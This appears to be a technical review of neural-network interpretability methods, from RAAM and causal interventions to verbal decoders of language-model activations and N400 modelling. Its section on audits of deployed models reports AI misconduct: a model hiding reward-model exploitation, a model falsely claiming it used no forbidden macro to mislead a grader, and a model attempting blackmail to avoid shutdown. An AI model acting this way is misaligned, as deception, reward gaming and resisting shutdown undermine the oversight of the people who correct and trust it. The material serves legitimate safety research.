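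The selection is a list of weights, a, with one weight for each option. To encourage the network to pick a single option, training adds a penalty:

Q(a) = Σ_i a_i²(1 − a_i)² + (Σ_i a_i² − 1)²

The penalty is zero if one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Splitting the choice evenly between two options gives a penalty of 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375.

After training, some roles matched familiar categories. Of the words that strongly activated role 9, 96 per cent were determiners such as "the" and "an". Role 10 separated every occurrence of "areas" from every occurrence of "area". Of the words with role 17, 82 per cent were verbs or adjectives, but only 4 per cent of verbs had that role, so it was not the network's general way of marking verbs.

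The system with the built-in structure gave exactly the right answer to 66.6 per cent of test questions, slightly below the 67.1 per cent for the system it was based on. That score is for a version with 600 symbols and 100 roles, not the smaller version whose interpretable roles Palangi and colleagues describe. Building the structure in guarantees that role–filler pairs exist, since everything the layer passes on has that form, but it doesn't show what any particular role contributes to an answer. The match between role 9 and determiners is a correlation, like a probe's score. Testing whether role 9 affects the answers would require an edit like those on SCAN.

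### Operating on the whole pattern

The edits on SCAN required a description of the code's parts. Another kind of experiment trains a network to transform one whole pattern into another without one. *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory* (Pollack, 1988) made this possible by introducing RAAM, a network designed to store trees of any shape in patterns of a fixed size.

A RAAM has a compressor, which turns two patterns of equal size into one pattern of that size, and a reconstructor, which does the reverse. To store the phrase "the old dog", the compressor first combines "old" and "dog", then combines the result with "the". The reconstructor splits the final pattern into "the" and a copy of the pattern for "old dog", then splits that copy into "old" and "dog". Back-propagation trains both halves together to reproduce each pair.

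The network produces the intermediate pattern for "old dog" and also has to reproduce it, so the training targets shift as the weights change. Pollack used a low learning rate to control this. Errors also build up because the reconstructor works on its own imperfect output, so he accepted errors of up to 0.2 in the activations for single words but only 0.05 for intermediate patterns.

In the follow-up paper *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations*, he tested whether another network could use such patterns directly. A RAAM had learned to represent each proposition of the form "X loved Y" as a pattern of 16 numbers, with four possible people in each place. He trained a separate network to turn the pattern for "X loved Y" into the one for "Y loved X". After training on 12 of the 16 propositions, it got the other four right.

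David Chalmers ran a larger version of this experiment in 1990 and described it in his reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. His sentences had the form "John loves Michael" or "Michael is loved by John". With five choices for each of the three words, there were 125 sentences of each kind. A RAAM compressed each sentence into 13 numbers. A second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, then learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive version. It trained on 75 pairs. For each of the other 50, the RAAM's reconstructor decoded the second network's output into the correct passive sentence. A network trained to turn passive patterns into active ones did equally well.

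The transformation network never unpacked the sentence into words. Chalmers considers this important because a symbol-processing system would have to extract "John" and "Michael" before rearranging them. A network that could only work by doing the same would be implementing such a system. He also points out that a table of memorized pairs would have failed on the 50 new ones.

The generalization was modest, however. Any two words in given positions, such as John as subject and Michael as object, appeared together in five active sentences, and on average three of those were in the training set. Chalmers had also trained the RAAM on all 250 sentences, so only the transformation was new. When he trained the RAAM on only a random sample of the sentences, it generalized poorly to the rest. A later paper, *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, argues that the main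 cause was his choice of codes for the words rather than the RAAM design, and reports perfect generalization with different codes.

Other networks can also read a RAAM's pattern without unpacking it step by step. The lecture notes *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory (RAAM)* describe an experiment in which a network produced all the words of a two- or three-word sentence at once, with no errors in 81 per cent of cases. Most of its mistakes replaced a noun with another noun or a verb with another verb.

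Like probes, the transformation networks are trained separately. They show that the information about who loves whom is in a form that a small network can use, not that the RAAM already used it this way. But they have to do more than a probe, because their output must be a pattern that the original reconstructor can decode.

### Removing a property

An experimenter can also test whether a network uses a property by trying to delete it from the network's representation. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring a property's importance by how much the network's performance changes after the deletion.

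If a linear probe can read the property, a projection can remove it. Let w be the direction along which the probe measures the property, and h the vector. The projection subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − [(w · h)/(w · w)] w

Here w · h is the sum of the products of matching numbers in w and h. The earlier probe for singular and plural subjects had the direction w = (3, −2, −1), and the example vector was h = (0.9, 0.2, 0.6), so w · h = 2.7 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.7 and w · w = 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. Subtracting (1.7/14)w, or about 0.121w, from h gives h′ ≈ (0.536, 0.443, 0.721). The probe's scores for singular and plural are now equal, so it gives each a probability of one-half.

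A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the experimenter trains a second probe on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. The network then continues its computation from the altered vectors.

Elazar and colleagues applied this approach to BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. For example, they asked whether BERT uses parts of speech to predict words. Across the properties they tested, a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much BERT relied on that property to predict words.

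A drop in performance has to be compared with a control, because removing many directions can do damage whatever they encode. If removing the same number of random directions lowers performance just as much, the experiment has not shown that the property matters. The removed directions may also carry related information. For example, removing the agent's sex from the sentence gestalt would remove part of the difference between the busdriver and the teacher, so the network might get the agent wrong even if it never used sex itself.

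A result with no drop is also hard to interpret. The projection removes only what a linear probe can find, and a property such as "exactly one of these two units is on" can survive it intact. A transformer may also store the same information at another token or recompute it in a later layer.

### Moving activity from one sentence to another

An interchange intervention replaces information instead of deleting it. The experimenter runs the network on one sentence, the source, and records part of the network's activity. The experimenter then runs the network on a second sentence, the base, and replaces the same part of its activity with the recorded activity.

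If a particular part of the sentence gestalt represents the agent, copying that part from the gestalt for "The teacher kissed the busdriver" (the source) into the gestalt for "The busdriver ate the steak" (the base) should change the agent to the teacher and leave the action and the patient unchanged. If the patient also changes, that part contains more than the agent. If nothing changes, the network takes the agent from somewhere else.

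*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) turns this into a general test of whether a network works in the same way as a simpler procedure. The procedure has an intermediate variable N, such as the agent, and the hypothesis is that activity at a location L in the network corresponds to N. For every base b and source s, the following should hold:

network's answer to b with L taken from s = procedure's answer to b with N taken from s

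If it holds for all pairs, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it leaves out detail but correctly predicts the effects of changing N. The paper applied the test to networks trained on natural language inference. The procedure came from natural logic, which works out how two sentences are related by combining the relations between their parts. For each intermediate result, the researchers searched the network for a location that could play the same role.

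Experimenters count how many pairs succeed, and the choice of pairs affects the result. With four equally common agents, a quarter of random pairs have the same agent in both sentences. For those pairs the procedure predicts no change, so even a location with no effect would pass. Only pairs whose predicted answer changes can provide much evidence.

Exchanging single units fails if the code is distributed, as the earlier two-unit code shows. In that code, the teacher eating soup is (0.5, 0) and the busdriver kissing the teacher is (0.5, 1). If the first is the base and the second is the source, moving only the agent's sex should produce the busdriver eating steak, (1, 0.5), which has a male agent and food. Exchanging the first unit changes nothing because both activations are 0.5. Exchanging the second gives (0.5, 1), which is the source event and has a male agent but no food.

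The exchange works along the direction in which both units rise equally. The two activations add up to 0.5 in the base and 1.5 in the source. Raising each unit by 0.5 gives the base the source's total without changing the difference between the units. The result is (1, 0.5), as predicted. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls this a distributed interchange intervention. Feng and colleagues similarly swapped the activity for two people along the directions that connect names with countries.

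The same test can serve as a training target. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to train a network so that exchanging its activity has the effects a chosen procedure predicts. Like Palangi and colleagues' method, this decides part of the internal structure in advance, but through training instead of architecture. A network trained this way is easier to interpret, but it is not evidence about what networks learn without such training.

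### When an edit works for the wrong reason

An edit can push a network into a state that no sentence would produce. Each unit in the sentence gestalt has an activation between 0 and 1, so adding 0.5 to a unit at 0.8 gives an impossible value of 1.3. Even if every activation is within range, the combination may be one that no sentence would produce. Training did not cover such patterns, so the network's answers may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

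This objection is most serious for removals, where the evidence is often a drop in performance, which a strange pattern could cause by itself. It is weaker against the edits on SCAN or a successful exchange, because a network in an abnormal state would be unlikely to repeatedly produce exactly the predicted answer.

Using only activity from real runs reduces the problem. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only interventions that set variables to values the model produces. In the paper's formal version, an experiment that exchanges n parts takes n + 1 inputs, one as the base and one as the source of each part. But combining parts from different inputs can still give a pattern that no single input would produce.

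A subtler problem is that an exchange along a direction can change the answer through units that don't affect it in normal use. Suppose one unit is 1 for male agents and 0 for female agents but has no outgoing connections. A second unit has a strong connection to the output for "busdriver" but stays at 0 for every sentence. The network identifies the agent through other units. Take a base with a female agent, (0, 0), and a source with a male agent, (1, 0), and exchange the direction in which both units rise together. The source's total is higher by 1, so each unit in the base rises by 0.5, to (0.5, 0.5). The second unit is now active and pushes the answer towards the busdriver.

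The edit took information about the agent's sex from a unit that has no effect and sent it through a connection that normally carries nothing, which researchers call a dormant pathway. The experiment therefore only appears to have found where the network represents the agent's sex. Exchanging both units completely would have revealed this, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged.

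Some exchanges along a direction remain credible despite the possibility of dormant pathways. A direction found by training usually includes some activity that has no effect, but the edit may still work mainly through activity the network normally uses. Checks like the complete exchange of both units can show whether it does. In the two-unit code with the busdriver and the teacher, both units used in the exchange along a direction varied from event to event and affected the answers.

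### Maps that can match anything

A distributed interchange intervention needs a rule, called an alignment map, for translating between the network's activity and the variables of the proposed procedure. In the two-unit example, the map is linear because it only adds and subtracts the activations. Most studies use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, for any neural network and any algorithm, some alignment map matches the two. We would then learn nothing about the network from a successful match.

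An unrestricted map can make a network give the predicted answer every time, even when no part of the vectors stands for the agent. The imaginary network described earlier gave every sentence a random vector and looked up the answers. For that network, the map can look up which sentence a vector belongs to, replace the busdriver with the teacher, and return the stored vector for the new sentence.

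Restricting the map to linear functions makes this much harder, but it assumes that networks encode their variables linearly. A linear map would miss any property a network used that no weighted sum can recover. Sutter and colleagues argue that once researchers allow more complex maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match. They conclude that causal abstraction is not enough for interpreting networks without further assumptions about how they encode information.

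Experimenters face a similar choice with probes, where a large hidden layer can memorize the labels, and similar controls can help. One is to fit the map on some sentences and test it on others, where the lookup table would fail. Another is to fit the same type of map to an untrained network. If the match is just as good there, it comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned in training. These controls can show that a particular map is too powerful, but a map that has learned general rules could still pass the test on new sentences. A match through a simple map is therefore better evidence about the network than an equally accurate match through a complex one.

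## Decoders that describe activations in words

A decoder that turned activations into sentences could describe things that nobody had trained a probe to find. The simplest such decoder is designed to reconstruct the sentence that produced the activations.

### Recovering the text from its vector

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues reconstructed text from the embeddings of two sentence encoders: GTR-base, which is used for text retrieval, and text-embeddings-ada-002, which OpenAI offered as a paid service. Their method, Vec2Text, guesses the text and then repeatedly corrects the guess.

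One network, the inverter, turns the target vector into a draft text. The original encoder then computes the draft's vector. According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a second network, the corrector, receives the target vector, the draft's vector, the difference between them and the words of the draft. The corrector writes a new draft, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose "The teacher kissed the busdriver" has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and the first draft is "The busdriver kissed the teacher", with the vector (0.8, 0.6). Cosine similarity, a common measure of closeness, multiplies the matching numbers, adds the products and divides by the lengths of both vectors. Both lengths are 1 here, so the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Subtracting the draft's vector from the original's gives (−0.2, 0.2), the direction in which the corrector should move the next draft's vector.

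After one correction, the drafts for 32-token Wikipedia passages had an average similarity of 0.96 to their targets, but none matched the original text exactly. With more correction, the best version of the method recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts word for word, a figure that *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) also cites. Morris and colleagues also recovered personal information from clinical notes, so anyone who stores such vectors should protect them much as they would the text itself.

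Exact recovery is strong evidence that a vector preserves nearly all the information in a short text, including word order. But it shows little about how the encoder represents the words' meaning. A decoder could recover "The pitcher hit the bat with the bat" word for word whether or not the vector distinguished the animal from the baseball bat. It could even do so from a vector that only listed the words in order. The decoder outputs only the sentence, which the experimenter already has in an interpretability experiment.

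### Asking one model about another's activity

A verbal decoder is meant to describe in words what a network's activity represents. The earliest ones needed no training. In Patchscopes, the experimenter copies a vector from one run of a language model into a second run that is prompted for a description, and lets the model continue the text. The difficulty is that the model was not trained to interpret its own activity in this form.

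LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the decoder to answer questions about a model's activations. The experimenter gives the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and records its activations during a conversation. The experimenter then inserts these activations into a second language model, adds a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and trains the second model to give the right answer, which is known from the instruction. The target model's weights do not change. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, another language model writes the instructions, questions and answers, so the training data are easy to produce but artificial.

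Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on more varied data and tested them on tasks quite unlike the training. The text given to their decoder states which layer the activity came from, then has a row of question marks, one for each recorded vector, and then the question. After the decoder's second layer, the procedure adds each recorded vector v to the decoder's own activity h at the matching question mark:

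h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 10), dividing it by its length gives (0, 1), and multiplying by 5 gives (0, 5), so h′ is (3, 9). A recorded vector of (0, 1000) would give the same result. The decoder can therefore read vectors from different layers, or even differences between two vectors, without separate adjustment.

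The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some came from LatentQA. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive, adapted from seven classification tasks. In the rest, the decoder received the activity for 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and had to predict up to 20 of the tokens before or after them. This prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. When Karvonen and colleagues held the size of the training set at 400,000 examples, including the prediction task improved most results.

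In the main tests, the decoder had to find information that the target model had learned but did not reveal. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, gave hints about a secret word without using it. The decoder named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads activations. Another model followed instructions that it received in encoded form and did not reveal, and the decoder got 59 per cent right, compared with 52 per cent. Methods that only prompt the target model, for instance by having it complete "The secret is...", did better than the decoder on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

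In another test, the decoder received the difference between a model's activity before and after training on harmful advice, such as risky investment tips. An automated investigator using the decoder's descriptions scored an average of 2 out of 5, enough to identify the topic of the training. An earlier method got the same score but needed about 100 trial runs to tune. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their decoder often guesses wrongly and that it gives an answer even when it has little evidence, because its training never rewarded it for expressing doubt.

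### Translating activity into text and back

Training a decoder on questions requires activations whose content the experimenters already know. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic removed this requirement by scoring a description on whether the activations can be rebuilt from it.

The system has two language models, both starting as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives one activation vector and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a vector. Training reduces the squared distance between this vector and the original. The reconstructor learns by ordinary back-propagation, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. In the version for publicly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions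 of each vector, and training makes it more likely to write those that led to closer reconstructions.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error)/(average squared distance from the mean vector)

If the vectors' average squared distance from their mean is 0.5 and the reconstructions' average squared error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always returning the mean vector would score 0. The trained systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

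This objective does not require the descriptions to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. This stage alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The descriptions keep the style of those summaries, and the researchers acknowledge that the summaries also introduce unknown biases.

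Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to depend mostly on their ordinary meaning rather than on a private code shared with the verbalizer. The verbalizer sometimes quotes a sentence, but it cannot copy out the whole text because its descriptions are shorter than the passages used in training.

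A description can score well and still omit something important. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, leaving out the hard property would lower a description's score by about 0.05 at most, although half of the network's output depended on that property.

Many of the descriptions also contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the effect varied too much to show whether any individual claim was true. All these claims are about the text,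 so anyone can check them by reading it, but there is no such check for claims about what the model suspects or intends.

The reconstructor makes one direct test possible, because it can turn an edited description into an intervention. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line referred to a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and reconstructed a vector from each version. They added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activity at that point. When the added difference was strong enough, Opus 4.6 stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often ended the second line with "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked cleanly only about half the time.

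### Whose knowledge the decoder reports

A verbal decoder is itself a language model, so its descriptions can include the many facts about the world stored in its own weights. If the target model has just read about the United States and the decoder outputs that the currency is the dollar, the decoder may have extracted only the country from the activations and supplied the currency itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether decoders report anything that is in the target model but not in its input text.

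The first test used six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations of verbal decoders. On Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder trained on LatentQA data averaged 64 per cent and Patchscopes averaged 38. The same language model also averaged 64 per cent when given the text and the question but no activations. On Ministral 8B, this text-only approach scored 68 per cent and the trained decoder scored 61. High scores on these questions are therefore not evidence that a decoder has read the target model's knowledge.

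Li and colleagues then trained an inverter, much like the one in Vec2Text, to reconstruct the input text from the activity, and gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary language model. The language model roughly matched the trained decoder on four of the six sets. This shows that recovering the text would be enough for most of these questions, though it doesn't prove that decoders work that way.

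For a stricter test, they invented people, gave each one a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target model on biographies of these people, which the decoder had not seen. They made three versions of the data. In the first, the attributes suited the names, so a name could suggest a country. In the second, the attributes were shuffled among the people. In the third, the attributes themselves were imaginary. The table gives the share of correct answers about a person's country.

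| Attributes | Text only, no activity | Patchscopes | Decoder trained on LatentQA data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Imaginary | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trained decoder's results look impressive only when a name gives a clue to the answer. When the decoder was given activity from the target model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. Li and colleagues also tested a decoder that had learned the imaginary facts on a target model that had not. A faithful decoder should have got nothing right, but the one trained on LatentQA data scored between 12 and 45 per cent, depending on the attribute. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list, but the decoder could only have learned the list from its own training.

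The zeros in the table may mean that the decoder could not read the facts, or that the activity for a bare name hardly contained them. Linear probes trained directly on the target's activity got only 18 to 38 per cent right on a larger set of imaginary people, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly correct.

Karvonen and colleagues replied with a version of the shuffled test that used 100 invented people. They trained the decoder only on the original model's activity, so its training could not have supplied the facts that the target model gained from further training. For the three publicly available models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with an untrained decoder to about 14 per cent with the full training set. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35 per cent. This is reasonable evidence that some information came from the activity, but a decoder with 14 per cent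 accuracy is not yet much use for learning an unknown fact. Karvonen and colleagues add that the target models answered over 80 per cent of open questions about these people but fell to near chance when the same facts were posed as yes-or-no questions, so the facts may not have been firmly encoded.

These experiments suggest several controls for any claim about a verbal decoder. The decoder should beat the same language model given only the text, and also given a text reconstructed from the activity. The answers should depend on facts that the target model has learned and the decoder hasn't. Li and colleagues also propose collecting inputs to which the target and the decoder would respond differently, to test whether the target's activity shifts the decoder's response towards the target's.

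Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their main accuracy tests. Their strongest result on hidden knowledge also needs cautious interpretation. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and the model had learned to exploit those errors and hide this. The verbalizer's descriptions sometimes named the study, although it was absent from the verbalizer's training texts. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held the information.

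A comparison between layers suggests that the verbalizer did more than repeat what it already knew. A verbalizer trained on activations from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, but those trained on a later layer did not. The later-layer verbalizers did often describe particular habits that the model had learned. If the verbalizer's initial knowledge explained everything, the choice of layer should have mattered less.

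### Words the model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues use no second language model, to keep a decoder's own knowledge out of the results. They look for activity that makes the target model itself more likely to say a particular word.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a very small change to the activity at one layer would alter the model's final activity at the same token and all later ones. In a single text, the answer depends partly on what that text happens to be doing with a concept. They therefore average over token positions and a thousand texts, which leaves the general tendency. The result is one table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read an activity vector h, they compute

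lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

where W_U is the table that the model normally uses to turn its final activity into a score for each token, and "norm" is a rescaling step. The output is a ranked list of words. Each token in the vocabulary also gets its own direction in the activity, so the experimenters can exchange one word's direction for another's.

For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, swaps like this produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

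To test whether these directions have a special role, they also built concept directions without the lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts about each concept. They split each of these into a part that a few lens directions could account for and a remainder. The lens part held only about 6 to 15 per cent of the variance, depending on the experiment, but produced most of the effect.

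| Exchange | Success with the lens directions themselves (%) | Lens part of the concept (%) | Remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names an item it has thought of | 88 | 59 | 5 |
| The model uses an unspoken middle step | 60 | 61 | 28 |

In the first row, success means the new item reached the model's top five answers; in the second, it means the predicted answer came first. When the experimenters held the concept's lens directions at their original values, the 28 per cent success rate fell to 6 per cent, so most of the remainder's effect also passed through the lens directions.

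However, much of the model's work does not depend on these directions. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, its word lists included "Spanish". Exchanging this for "French" changed the model's answer about the language of the passage, and changed its example of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the exchange, even though the word was decodable in that task too.

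In another experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines at about the right place, which requires some record of their length, but numbers appeared in its word lists only when the researchers asked for the length or for something that depended on it. The lens directions accounted for no more than a tenth of the variance in activity at any layer, and most of the features outside them concerned grammar and other routine processing. The model could still classify sentiment and judge whether sentences were grammatical after the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token. The most extensive removal reduced its accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero.

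The lens may miss things that the model could report, because it has directions only for concepts that fit into a single token and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when many brain processes can use it at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the lens directions serve some of the same functions, but take no position on whether the model has experiences. Their results suggest that even a verbal decoder that accurately reported what a model could put into words might leave out most of the model's activity.

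### An older network that answered questions about a hidden pattern

Like a verbal decoder, the Sentence Gestalt model's read-out network combines a hidden pattern with a question to produce an answer. But the read-out network also shaped the gestalt during training, whereas a verbal decoder reads activity from a model whose weights stay fixed, so training can improve only the decoder.

When the Sentence Gestalt model adds a spoon to a sentence about eating soup that never mentioned one, the model itself must have learned the connection between soup and spoons. If a verbal decoder mentioned a spoon, the connection might exist only in the decoder. The read-out network's answers are also part of the model's behaviour, whereas a decoder's answers describe another model and can be false even when they sound sensible.

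Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. After the training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its lens lists, and removing the directions for those words largely undid the improvement. As with the queries to the Sentence Gestalt model, training on answers to questions had changed the representation the model used.

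### Use in audits of deployed models

Anthropic has used these methods to examine models before releasing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe this work on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and report other evidence for several of the readings.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions of its activity referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. The Russian example had a prompt that mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian began before that word. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that the training data included foreign-language conversations in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and they found such examples when they searched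 the data. This is the most convincing confirmation of the descriptions in the account, because they led to a prediction about something outside the model that the researchers could check directly.

In another test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool on a problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how features from a sparse autoencoder affect an output, supported this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. The graphs do not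 test that conclusion about intent.

The evidence for the reading of Mythos Preview is less direct. During training, the model used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in its output. The researchers studied this kind of reasoning in a simpler test with Opus 4.6, in which the user asked for an odd number but the system's instructions rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. It gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to its activations. This supports the method, but the test used a different model and relied on the method's own reconstructor. The behaviour was also fragile, and apparently did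 not occur in the public version of the model.

The descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognized tests without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. In ordinary coding sessions, this flagged 2 of 50 conversations, both about designing evaluations. The rate of flagged responses exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The researchers could not observe the model's beliefs directly, so they changed conditions that should affect them. Pushing the activations towards or away from a direction for "being tested" changed the rate as expected, and rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it the same. They conclude that the rate is useful for comparing conditions but does not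 measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

Gurnee and colleagues found separate evidence that such recognition can affect behaviour. They used a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens lists included "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. In most of the other runs the model still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

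## Comparing the network's updates with brain recordings

St. John and McClelland built the Sentence Gestalt model to explain how people understand sentences, so researchers can also compare its internal activity with people's brain activity. Scalp electrodes record how strongly the brain responds to each word, though they can't recover anything like a gestalt.

The N400 is a negative voltage over the top and back of the head that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Every word produces one, but it is larger when the word fits its context poorly. For example, "dog" produces a larger N400 than "sugar" at the end of "I take my coffee with cream and". Researchers usually measure it as the average voltage between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the word. They disagree about whether it reflects retrieving the word's meaning, fitting that meaning into the sentence, or the failure of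 a prediction.

*Modelling the N400 brain potential as change in a probabilistic representation* (Rabovsky, Hansen and McClelland, 2018) proposed that the N400 reflects how much a word changes the reader's representation of the event.

### The semantic update

They measured this change in the Sentence Gestalt model as the semantic update, which for word n is

SU(n) = Σ_i |a_i(n) − a_i(n − 1)|

Here a_i(n) is the activation of gestalt unit i after word n, and the vertical bars mean that falls count as much as rises. Suppose a gestalt has three units, with activations of (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) after "I take my coffee with cream and". If "sugar" changes them to (0.1, 0.8, 0.5), the update is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. If "dog" changes them to (0.9, 0.1, 0.6), it is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.4. Without the bars, the rises and falls for "dog" would partly cancel, and the sum would be 0.2.

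Calculating the update requires no queries, so the read-out network matters only during training.

### Sixteen effects in an artificial world

Rabovsky and colleagues trained ten networks on a new artificial world with 12 actions and 36 objects. Most actions have a likely object and a less likely one of the same kind. For example, when a man or woman plays something, it is chess 70 per cent of the time and Monopoly 30 per cent. People never play backgammon, although they sometimes like it or look at it. The output describes things by their features, so backgammon shares "game" and "entertaining" with chess.

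The researchers then tested 16 effects from earlier N400 experiments. The table gives some of the average differences in the update, calculated from the midpoints of the paper's confidence intervals.

| Word with the larger update | Word with the smaller update | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The man plays *salmon* | The man plays *chess* | 1.39 |
| The man plays *backgammon* | The man plays *chess* | 0.42 |
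| The man plays *Monopoly* | The man plays *chess* | 0.24 |
| *Chess* after an unrelated word | *Chess* after "chess" | 0.71 |
| At breakfast, the man *plants* | At breakfast, the man *eats* | 1.40 |
| At breakfast, the eggs *eat* | At breakfast, the man *eats* | 0.20 |

The updates broadly followed the N400 in all 16 cases, including those where people show little or no difference, but some matches were weaker. In people, how expected a word is can matter much more than whether it is plausible, whereas in the network the difference for "Monopoly" is only about a sixth of that for "salmon". Rabovsky and colleagues attribute this to their artificial world, in which even the less likely object is fairly common and shares features with the likely one.

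The last row of the table concerns reversal anomalies, such as "For breakfast the eggs would only eat". These had puzzled researchers because the sentence is absurd but the N400 at "eat" is small. In the model, the update is small because the network continues to treat the eggs as the thing eaten, as its answers to queries show. The same tendency to favour typical events weakened the network's response for "steak" in the example of the dainty adult.

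That simulation was rather easy, since eggs had never been agents in training. Rabovsky and colleagues therefore also simulated a Dutch experiment with sentences that translate literally as "The fox on the poacher hunted", where either participant can be an agent. The update at the verb was about 0.37 larger than in the normal version, and 2.35 larger when the verb was unrelated to the participants. The network's answers to the queries left it unclear who was hunting whom.

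The size of the update depends on more than a phrase's probability. In ordinary sentences, the N400 tends to shrink from word to word, and so did the update. But the probability of successive phrases in the test sentences did not rise steadily: from the second phrase to the fifth, it was 0.36, 1, about 0.5 and 1. Even a phrase that the network could in principle have predicted with certainty changed the gestalt, though less when it came later in the sentence.

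The match with brain recordings also depends on measuring changes in the hidden gestalt layer instead of in the network's answers. In people, the difference in brain response between fitting and unfitting words grows early in childhood and later shrinks. During training, the corresponding difference in the gestalt also grew and then shrank, while the difference in the answers kept growing. As the read-out weights become stronger, a smaller change in the gestalt can produce the same change in the answers.

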